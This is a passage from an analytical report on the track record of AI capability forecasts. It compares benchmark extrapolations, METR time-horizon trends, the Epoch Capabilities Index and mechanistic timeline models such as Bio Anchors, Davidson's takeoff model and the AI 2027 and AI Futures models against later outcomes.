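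OpenAI used a similar law to accurately forecast GPT-4's loss before the model had finished training. It fitted the curve to models that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computation. Few of the economic forecasts in earlier sections were nearly as accurate over such a range.

Loss is easy to predict because it averages over a vast number of small predictions, whereas a task may require many of them to be right in a row. If an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right, a model that gets each token right 70 per cent of the time solves 3 per cent of the problems. At 80 per cent it solves 11 per cent, at 90 per cent it solves 35 per cent, and at 95 per cent it solves 60 per cent. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply while accuracy per token improves steadily, so the early scores give a forecaster almost no trend to extend. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues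 argued that all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models.

David Owen tested how well trends predict scores on tasks, rather than loss. He extrapolated scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, to models with ten times as much computation. The average score was off by 6 percentage points, but scores on individual tasks were off by 18. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published data on how task scores change with scale and found that a simple scaling law fitted closely in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes in the set-up, such as which text researchers used to measure the loss, could change the trend completely.

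Scaling laws predict a model's loss very well, but few people care about loss for its own sake. Like other curves fitted to compute, scaling laws are closer to reduced-form models than to theories of learning.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, helped compare the 421 forecasts with the outcomes. Where the table gives two starting scores, the second dates from after OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering.

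| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

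The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast missed by 7 points, only slightly better than the 9-point miss of a forecast of no change from o3's score. On Cybench, the median missed by 20 points, but a no-change forecast would have missed by 47.

No single rate of progress would have fit all of these benchmarks. In the imaginary benchmark at the start of this report, the ratio of right to wrong answers doubled each year. On the real benchmarks, that ratio rose 1.7-fold from o3's score on SWE-bench Verified, 2.2-fold from o3's score on FrontierMath, and more than eightfold on Cybench and OSWorld. A forecaster needed a separate trend for each benchmark, and some were too new to show much of a trend.

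A few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts. Epoch AI guesses from these rationales that the median forecast was too low partly because people reasoned that the test looked hard instead of extending the existing trend. Many also expected companies to hide high scores because these would draw attention to their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. This causal argument was sensible, but it made the forecasts worse.

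On RE-Bench, people who forecast a score between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely more on past rates of improvement, and the actual score fell in that range. Those who forecast more than 1.2 tended to argue from causes, such as fast feedback on the tasks and the strengths of reasoning models. Some of their forecasts exceeded the maximum possible score of about 1.8. People who extrapolated from past rates also disagreed with each other, because their results depended on which stretch of data they used.

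The causal arguments about SWE-bench Verified were mostly true. Companies did train for the test, and its tasks suited reasoning models. Yet the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI calls this "slightly puzzling" and suggests that chance may partly explain it.

A statistical forecast was also too high. Early in 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the best method from their backtest to predict that systems with the best supporting software would score 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026, one point from the crowd's forecast. They warned that their forecast might be too low because it left out the recent gains from letting models think for longer. It was 6 points too high, so raising it to account for those gains would have made it less accurate.

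Five benchmarks over one year is a small sample, and the RE-Bench outcome comes from a single model on five of the seven problems. The forecasters were also an unusual group. They were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, though that half was no more accurate than the rest. The same forecasters did less well on AI companies' revenue, which they underestimated by almost half.

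### Experts and the mathematics olympiad

Forecasts that relied more on judgement did much worse over three years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for experts and for superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. Four of the questions about AI have resolved, three on benchmarks and one on whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. For the olympiad question, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

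This shows that neither a good general record nor knowledge of the field kept forecasters from underestimating AI. It doesn't prove that a trend line would have done better, because the questions had longer horizons than the AI Digest's and reasoning models arrived in between. The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, but many of its questions concern 2030 or later, so it provides little evidence about accuracy so far. Sarma and colleagues say the whole field has too few resolved forecasts to check forecasters' calibration. They also report that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two rounds of a large survey, held a year apart.

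In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, looked for a question on which their views differed. Christiano expected progress to be fairly smooth, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. They settled on whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the olympiad, under the contestants' time limits, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent.

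In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had the better forecast, though he too had thought gold was unlikely. The result is modest evidence for his view, because he had given it twice the probability that the other forecaster had. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1.

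Christiano had also given a chance of less than 4 per cent that an AI system would solve the hardest problem under the same conditions, and neither system solved it in 2025. A Google DeepMind system had solved the hardest problem of 2024, but took far longer than contestants are allowed. This part of the exchange slightly favours Christiano, since he expected a failure that most people would also have expected. Neither forecaster had a long series of olympiad scores to extend, so the result tests their general views of AI more than it tests trend extrapolation.

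### METR's line

METR avoids the problem of short-lived tests by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve gives a 50% chance of success. When agents master the old tasks, METR can add longer ones without changing the unit.

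In its first paper, in March 2025, METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that it may have begun doubling every four months in 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. The table extends the trend from that point to the release dates of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Doubling time | 5 February 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
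|---|---|---|
| 207 days, the long trend | 3.2 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Four months, the possible faster trend | 7 hours | 24 hours |
| 89 days, which METR fitted later | 15 hours | 76 hours |
| METR's estimate | 12 hours | about a work week |

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The work-week figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a news report on METR's latest results.

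The choice of time window mattered more than the choice to extrapolate. The long trend, fitted to six years of data, gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of almost four after less than a year. The four-month trend's forecasts were too low by a factor of about 1.7 on both dates, assuming a 40-hour work week. Those forecasts were respectable, but in early 2025 the four-month trend was based on a handful of recent models, and a cautious forecaster would have had good reason to prefer the long trend.

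The 89-day line's close match in February 2026 isn't a successful forecast, because METR published the line only a week before Opus 4.6 came out and had fitted it to models from most of the year in question. The months after February were a fairer test. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, an 89-day doubling time gives 62 hours for September, and a four-month doubling time gives 40.

METR also changed how it measured time horizons during the test. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new software for running them. This raised the estimates for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11 per cent, and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. The trend became steeper as a result, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' estimated time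 horizons by up to 20 per cent. Changes of this size could explain part of the long trend's error, but not all of it, because the trend was off by a factor of almost four.

Uncertainty about the individual models is larger. Lee reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had few left to set an upper limit. If we take the starting hour as exact, those limits correspond to doubling times of 149 and 57 days. Both are shorter than 207 days, so the long trend fails anywhere in the interval. But Lee is right that nobody could tell from this one model whether progress had accelerated again. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

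Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and now works at METR, had come third in the AI Digest survey. She published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Weeks later, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update and found that the exponential trend had continued. Faisal gives the new doubling time as about 3.6 months. METR has again fitted this number to past data and will need new models to test it.

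Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample. METR says its times are probably too long, because the people it hired lacked the context a regular employee would have. If every time is twice as long as it should be, the line moves down by one doubling and its slope stays the same. The objection therefore weakens claims about what AI can do today more than claims about how fast it is improving, unless the error is proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones.

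### From half the time to nearly always

An employer may want an agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time. METR has too few suitable tasks to measure this directly. In 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a way to calculate it. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. The chance of success then halves over a fixed length, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

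P = 2^(−t/T)

In the formula P = 0.5^(t/T), P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and T is the 50% time horizon. The formula gives an 80% time horizon of 0.32T and a 99% time horizon of about T/70. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose T is about an hour, it predicts an 80% time horizon of 19 minutes. METR had measured about 15 minutes.

This is a small mechanistic model, since it derives one quantity from an idea about why agents fail. A long task has many steps, and one bad step can ruin it. A testable implication is that doubling the length of a task should square the chance of success, because the agent faces the same risk twice.

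OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agents' success rates on the company's own research tasks. In October 2026, agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The model squares the success rate when task length doubles, so it predicts 21 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours, but the actual rate was 35 per cent. In March, agents completed 23 per cent of the shorter tasks, which gives a prediction of 5 per cent for the longer ones, but the actual rate was 13 per cent. In both months, agents completed many more of the longer tasks than the model predicts.

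The tasks may have differed in more than length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. A person can spend hours watching a training run without doing anything difficult, so the time a task takes a person doesn't always measure how many chances an agent has to fail.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest the same explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every task had a 50 per cent chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed all six times on fewer than 2 per cent of them. GPT-5 could do some of the tasks and not others, so random slips explain only part of its failures.

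A mixture of easy and hard tasks looks, on average, like a failure rate that falls as the task goes on, because an agent that has got through the first hour is probably working on a task it can do. Gus Hamilton later fitted METR's data with a curve that allows for this, and found that a falling rate generally fits better than a constant one. The curve has one extra parameter, k:

P = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

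When k is 1, this is Ord's model. The table shows how much the difference matters for an agent with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours.

| Success rate needed | Constant failure rate | Falling rate, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

If time horizons double every four months and k stays the same, the 99% time horizon reaches 12 hours after about two years in Ord's model, and after almost three and a half years if k is 0.6. Ord's formula was a useful first guess for success rates near 50%. It was attractive because it could also estimate time horizons for high success rates, but it is much less safe there because there is so little data that a forecaster has to trust the shape of the curve.

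### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI has another way to build a long series. The method appears in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and it places every model and every benchmark on a single scale:

score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if a third model was tested on both benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They didn't include the models' release dates or how much computation each had used, yet the best models' capability rose in a roughly straight line over time.

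Ho and colleagues then ran a holdout test, using only models from before September 2024 and extending the line for a year. The line slightly underestimated progress, but did well considering how hard the test was. They chose that date to challenge their method, since OpenAI's first reasoning model came out that month and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

A test for a change in pace found one in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. In simulations with no acceleration, the same method falsely reported one 38 per cent of the time. Growth in METR's time horizons also seemed to speed up at around the same time, which makes a false alarm less likely, though both series include many of the same models.

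The scale now underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different units. In data up to December 2025, the index had risen about 15 points a year since the speed-up. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so extending that rate predicts about 166 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167. This is probably the best result for trend extrapolation in AI so far, and the forecast reached nine months beyond the data.

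The index did less well when forecasters converted it into time horizons. Ho and colleagues estimated how their scale relates to METR's, and their trend implies a horizon of about 27 hours for September 2026, while the reported horizon was a work week. That was still closer than the forecast from either of METR's early trends.

OpenAI's own version of the index has risen a little faster than Epoch AI's, gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025 against 14 since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's figures. The figures for Anthropic are further from the trend. An investigation by METR, quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per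 cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Both findings can be true. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, which would speed up the company's progress without speeding up the frontier's. But METR also had access to unreleased models. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who saw only public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. If he's right, a public index can stay on trend for months after progress inside a company has sped up.

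### Whether anyone could have foreseen reasoning models

Reasoning models are the obvious candidate for a structural break that a mechanistic forecaster could have predicted, because the main ideas behind them were already public. Researchers knew from chess and Go that a program plays better if it has longer to search, and in 2021 Andy Jones measured how far extra computation during play could replace computation during training in a board game. By 2022 it was also well known that language models solve more problems if they write out their steps.

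A forecaster who put these facts together could have expected large gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and the model can then be trained on its own successful attempts. The timing would have been much harder to predict, because people had tried for years to make language models reason better and most of the attempts had produced little. An equally well-argued forecast in 2022 that reasoning would work "soon" could have been two years early.

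The timing also doesn't quite match the arrival of reasoning models. Ho and colleagues date the change in pace to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning model. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out reasoning models as the cause, but other causes are possible, and a forecaster watching for reasoning models would have missed them.

Knowing about the mechanism after it had arrived gave people a reason to raise their forecasts at the end of 2024, which would have made those forecasts more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster who refitted a trend line every few months would have picked up the faster pace during 2025 without knowing its cause, much as Lucas's forecasters did when they shifted their constants. This forecaster would have been only months late, and the 2025 results don't show that anyone who reasoned from causes was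 consistently earlier.

### The same trend on real work

Most of these forecasts concern tasks that a computer can grade. Naam compares them with how agents perform inside AI companies. He estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR's figures for how long tasks take humans might be up to ten times too high for an expert who already knows the project, which would explain much of the gap. The rest is probably because real work is messier.

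A fixed gap would only make the predicted capabilities arrive later. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if time horizons double every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because the 80% time horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks give a different impression. If we treat its two groups of tasks as three and six hours long and fit the curve with a falling failure rate, the 50% time horizon is roughly 40 minutes in March and 2.3 hours in October. It doubled about every three and a half months, which is close to METR's latest figure. This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. But agents could improve quickly on long tasks while still failing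 at a persistent share of short ones, in which case the trend would hold for the 50% time horizon but not for the 80% horizon.

The gap between benchmark scores and useful work is widest on tasks that can't be marked automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's November results. In one task, described by Newsroom America, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

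## How well mechanistic models have predicted AI capability

Forecasters can extend a trend line to predict next year's score on a test, but no test score marks the point at which AI could do a person's whole job. To estimate that date, they have mostly built mechanistic models. Many of these models forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. Some recent ones forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do all the programming at a leading AI company faster and more cheaply than its best engineers.

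Neither existed by December 2026, so most of these forecasts can't be scored yet. We can still check the models' inputs, look for mistakes in their equations, and see how far the predicted dates move when the builders revise the models.

| Published | Model | What sets the date | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Moravec | The brain's operations per second | Human-level AI | 2010 |
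| 1999 | Moravec, revised | The brain's operations per second | Human-level AI | 2040 |
| About 2000 | Kurzweil, and separately Legg | The brain's operations per second | Human-level AI | Late 2020s |
| 2020 | Cotra's biological anchors | Computation to train a brain-like system | AI as important as the Industrial Revolution | About 2050 |
| 2023 | Davidson's takeoff model | Training computation, plus AI's help with research | AI that can do every task in the economy | About 2040 |
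| 2025 | Epoch AI's GATE | Training computation, plus AI's help with research | AGI | 2034 |
| April 2025 | AI 2027 timelines model | Time horizons, plus AI's help with research | Superhuman coder | 2027–2028 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model | Time horizons, computation and labour | Superhuman coder | End of 2031 |

### Matching the brain's speed

The earliest models compare computers with the brain. A forecaster estimates how many operations the brain performs per second, assumes that computers keep getting faster at a steady rate, and works out when they will catch up:

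years = doubling time × log₂(brain speed/computer speed)

If computer speeds double every 18 months, computers would take about 15 years to match a brain 1,000 times as fast as today's computers, and about 30 years to match one a million times as fast.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, and he expected human-level AI in 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, ahead of schedule, but the speed wasn't enough to produce human-level AI. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. At about the same time Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted the late 2020s, as Ray Kurzweil did.

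The AI Futures Project's forecasters think this method has a surprisingly good record compared with what most people expected at the time. That is generous, because Moravec's first predicted date was wrong and the other dates haven't arrived. Kurzweil and Legg look good now because many forecasters have moved their predictions close to theirs, but all of those forecasters could still be wrong.

### Biological anchors

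In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train, rather than run, an AI system comparable to a human brain. She called these guesses biological anchors. The lowest is roughly the computation a person's brain does as they grow up, and the highest is the computation all animal brains have done over evolution. The guesses in between are for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and they depend on whether it has to plan seconds or years ahead.

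Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them. If C₀ is the effective compute of today's largest training run, C* is the amount needed and g is the yearly growth multiple, then

years = log(C*/C₀)/log(g)

and g is the growth in spending times the growth in computation per dollar times the growth in algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The gap to AGI was about 12 orders of magnitude, and Cotra's median date was around 2050.

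In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks why Cotra's Bio Anchors model, despite its many good assumptions, gave a date that now looks some 20 years too late. He compares its inputs, and those of the model Tom Davidson built on it in 2023, with later measurements by Epoch AI. In his account, Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They made a small mistake by ignoring the growing length of training runs, and a large one by putting algorithmic progress at about 30 per cent a year. The later estimate is about 200 per cent, a tripling each year.

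Errors in a growth rate accumulate over 12 orders of magnitude of growth. Alexander puts total annual growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold in the old models and 10.7-fold in reality. He draws on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, but Crox puts the two rates at 2.5-fold and about 12-fold.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to grow by 12 orders of magnitude | Date, counting from 2020 |
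|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (old, Crox) | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (old, Alexander) | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold (measured, Alexander) | 11.7 | 2032 |
| 12-fold (measured, Crox) | 11.1 | 2031 |

The two measured rates differ mainly because Alexander has physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year and Crox has it growing at least fourfold. This changes the date by only about half a year. The difference between their old rates changes it by almost nine years, and Crox's old rate looks more reliable. Davidson's settings had the share of world output spent on chips growing 19 per cent a year, the share of chips used for training growing 55 per cent, world output growing 3 per cent and software improving about 23 per cent. These multiply to 2.3-fold growth, and small allowances for population growth and better chips bring it close to 2.5. Alexander's old rate of 3.6 is also his figure for the actual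 growth in physical computation, so he may have used the same number twice by mistake.

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude a year, if the old models projected 3.6-fold growth, but only a little over half if they projected 2.5-fold growth. In the second case, the rest comes from physical computation, which grew about twice as fast as Davidson's model projected. The claim that the models got spending and chip prices about right then overstates the accuracy of at least Davidson's model. Neither model kept growth constant, so the table is only a rough guide to how they worked.

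### One paper about image recognition

Cotra acknowledged spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation a program needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less than AlexNet had. The amount had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 per cent a year.

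She then lengthened the halving time, arguing that researchers can work directly on a narrow test like AlexNet's, while nobody could yet work directly on AGI. Training AGI might also require progress on several problems, such as vision and language. A gain of 30 per cent a year means a halving time of about 32 months, twice what Hernandez and Brown had found.

Those arguments were reasonable, but they made the forecast worse. If Cotra had used the 16-month figure unadjusted, she would have removed about a third of the error in this input. The rest came from the choice of AlexNet. Alexander says later research found algorithmic progress about ten times faster on some tasks than on others. It is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and AlexNet's task was easy.

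The threefold figure is also an estimate, because nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from how much computation different systems need to reach the same performance, and the result depends on the performance they choose. Crox warns that the gains may not work like a multiplier on computation.

### What the critics got right

Much of the early criticism focused on the anchors, but they turned out to matter less than the growth rate. At 3.6-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the computation needed moves the date by less than two years. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that plans hours to days ahead, barely changes the forecast. This was partly luck, because the high and low anchors happened to cancel out. If the computation needed rises in proportion to how far ahead the system must plan, going from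 one second to one year adds 7.5 orders of magnitude, which delays the date by more than 13 years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole method was flawed. According to Alexander, he distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first, so the date should be earlier than Cotra's. No new approach of that kind has appeared, and more computation has kept producing better systems. Yudkowsky now looks closer than Cotra on the date, but he gave no way to calculate how much sooner AGI would arrive, and progress sped up for a different reason from the one he gave.

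The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist called Cotra's model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. That criticism has held up poorly, since AI progress hasn't had to wait for decades of cheaper chips. But he also identified the model's largest error when he complained, in an aside, that Cotra had based her algorithmic forecast on one paper about image classifiers and spent her time on the wrong inputs.

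Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made the most useful criticism, though he had two more years of data. He expected faster algorithmic progress and objected that the model treated its growth rates as single known values. Cotra's model put the chance of dates as early as today's typical forecast at less than 10 per cent. On Alexander's figures, letting algorithmic progress range from 30 to 200 per cent a year would have given waits of 13 to 22 years even with the other inputs unchanged, but Cotra would still have had to learn from someone else that 200 per cent was plausible.

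### Correcting Davidson's model

Davidson added AI's own contribution to research. In his model, as effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy and in AI research. It takes two orders of magnitude to go from 1 to 20 per cent of tasks, and four more to reach 100 per cent. Software improves according to

growth in software efficiency = (growth in research inputs)^1.25

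so each doubling of research inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. The inputs include AI labour, which lets progress speed itself up. With 2022 algorithms, Davidson's model needed 10³⁶ FLOP to train AI that could do everything. Its central date was about 2040, although Alexander quotes 2043.

Epoch AI's GATE puts a similar mechanism inside a model of the whole economy, in which investors choose how much to spend on computation. Its forecast of 2034 is too recent to judge.

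Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's faster growth rates and lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in computation and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Less computation needed | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

He then looked at several scenarios, some with slower growth as money and chips run short, and settled on about 2030. Alexander presents this date as the result of putting Epoch AI's numbers into the model, and says it "matches the current vibes". But the measured growth rates alone give 2034. The rest of the change comes from Crox's own estimate that AI systems in late 2024 could do 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which he admits is hard to base on data.

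The corrected date of 2030 doesn't show that Davidson's model works, because Crox made the corrections after seeing five years of progress and AGI hasn't arrived yet. The date's agreement with current opinion is weak evidence, since the people who hold that opinion have seen the same progress. The software equation hasn't passed a test either. Crox already knew that the yearly gain was threefold, so he raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4-fold a year to match it (2.4^1.25 is about 3).

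Some of the structure has held up. Effective compute has been a useful way to describe progress since 2020, and Crox could find the faulty inputs and replace them within a few years. The central claim, that AI will be able to do everything once effective compute passes a certain amount, is untested. Moravec's 2010 forecast failed because of a similar claim. Crox's most aggressive scenario, in which AI could do every task by the end of 2026, was wrong.

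### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its research supplements included a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. One version of the model extended the trend in METR's time horizons. The other predicted when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, then added estimates of how long AI would need to get from there to real programming work.

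The time-horizon version started from tasks that take a person 15 minutes, which AI could then do 80 per cent of the time, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40 to 45 per cent of their probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. On that curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The forecasters also had to choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Eli Lifland chose ten years. The table counts a year as 2,000 working hours. It leaves out AI's help with research, which the model added afterwards.

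| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Months with steady doubling | Months with accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

The last row is deliberately absurd. On the accelerating curve, AI's time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it is at the start. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, pointed this out in a June 2025 critique. Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the superhuman coder by only eight months, so the date depends far more on the curve's shape than on the measured starting horizon. The first version of the model also treated the 10 per cent as certain.

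Titotal also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months. When he ran the model backwards, its equation for AI's help with research implied that research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times its normal speed, which would mean AI had slowed it down. He also found that the best-known chart of the forecast, which the AI Futures Project and Alexander had both shared, didn't come from the model.

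The forecasters accepted some of this. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they say that a bug caused the backwards result, and that fixing it delays the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by nine months. Fixing all the problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few small ones the forecasters found themselves, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

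They defended the accelerating curve, partly because it allows for an infinite time horizon, and said they should have given it more weight. They also argued that a 2,000-year task needs almost the same skills as a 1,000-year task, so later doublings should be easier. In reply to an earlier version of this argument, Titotal wrote that their curve would take AI from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. He asked what could improve so much in that time, since a new model takes longer to train.

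The forecasters reasonably argue that the curve must bend upwards at some point, but this doesn't establish when. METR's data don't settle this, as titotal's two curves show. The forecasters also argue, more generally, that people have to plan around some date, and that a flawed model with intuition is better than intuition alone. That may be true, but repairs and bug fixes moved the model's date by 27 months without any new data about AI, so nobody should have put much weight on whether it gave 2027 or 2029. One of the forecasters later wrote that the team first chose 2027 for AGI based on his own judgement and a crude early version of one model, and did most of the modelling afterwards.

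### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Model replaced the old one in December 2025. It still starts from time horizons, but it calculates how fast computation, researchers and AI assistance improve algorithms. It also has a separate stage for research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. With Lifland's settings, the typical run of the old model had produced a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one gave December 2031. He breaks down the five years as follows:

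- about two years because AI helps research less before coding is fully automated
- about one year because computation and staff grow more slowly
- about one year because research also needs computation for experiments, which the old model ignored
- about one year from new estimates of other inputs.

As a group, the forecasters pushed their forecasts back by three to five years, which they attribute more to better modelling than to new evidence. Part of the modelling improvement was correcting a simple oversight. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find.

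The dates then moved back. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project brought the automated coder about a year and a half closer in Kokotajlo's forecast, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. (An automated coder is a slightly weaker milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI.)

The August revision made the dates slightly earlier again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published the arithmetic of their three-parameter model. If AI's speed-up of programmers is U₀ today, its excess over 1 doubles every D months, and an automated coder needs a speed-up of U*, then

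months = D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. These estimates give a wait of 21 months from August 2026, or until May 2028. If AI speeds up programmers by a factor of only 1.04, the low end of a METR study, the wait is 44 months. If the factor is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, it is 13 months. The formula is less sensitive than the accelerating curve, but uncertainty about today's speed-up alone moves the date by two and a half years.

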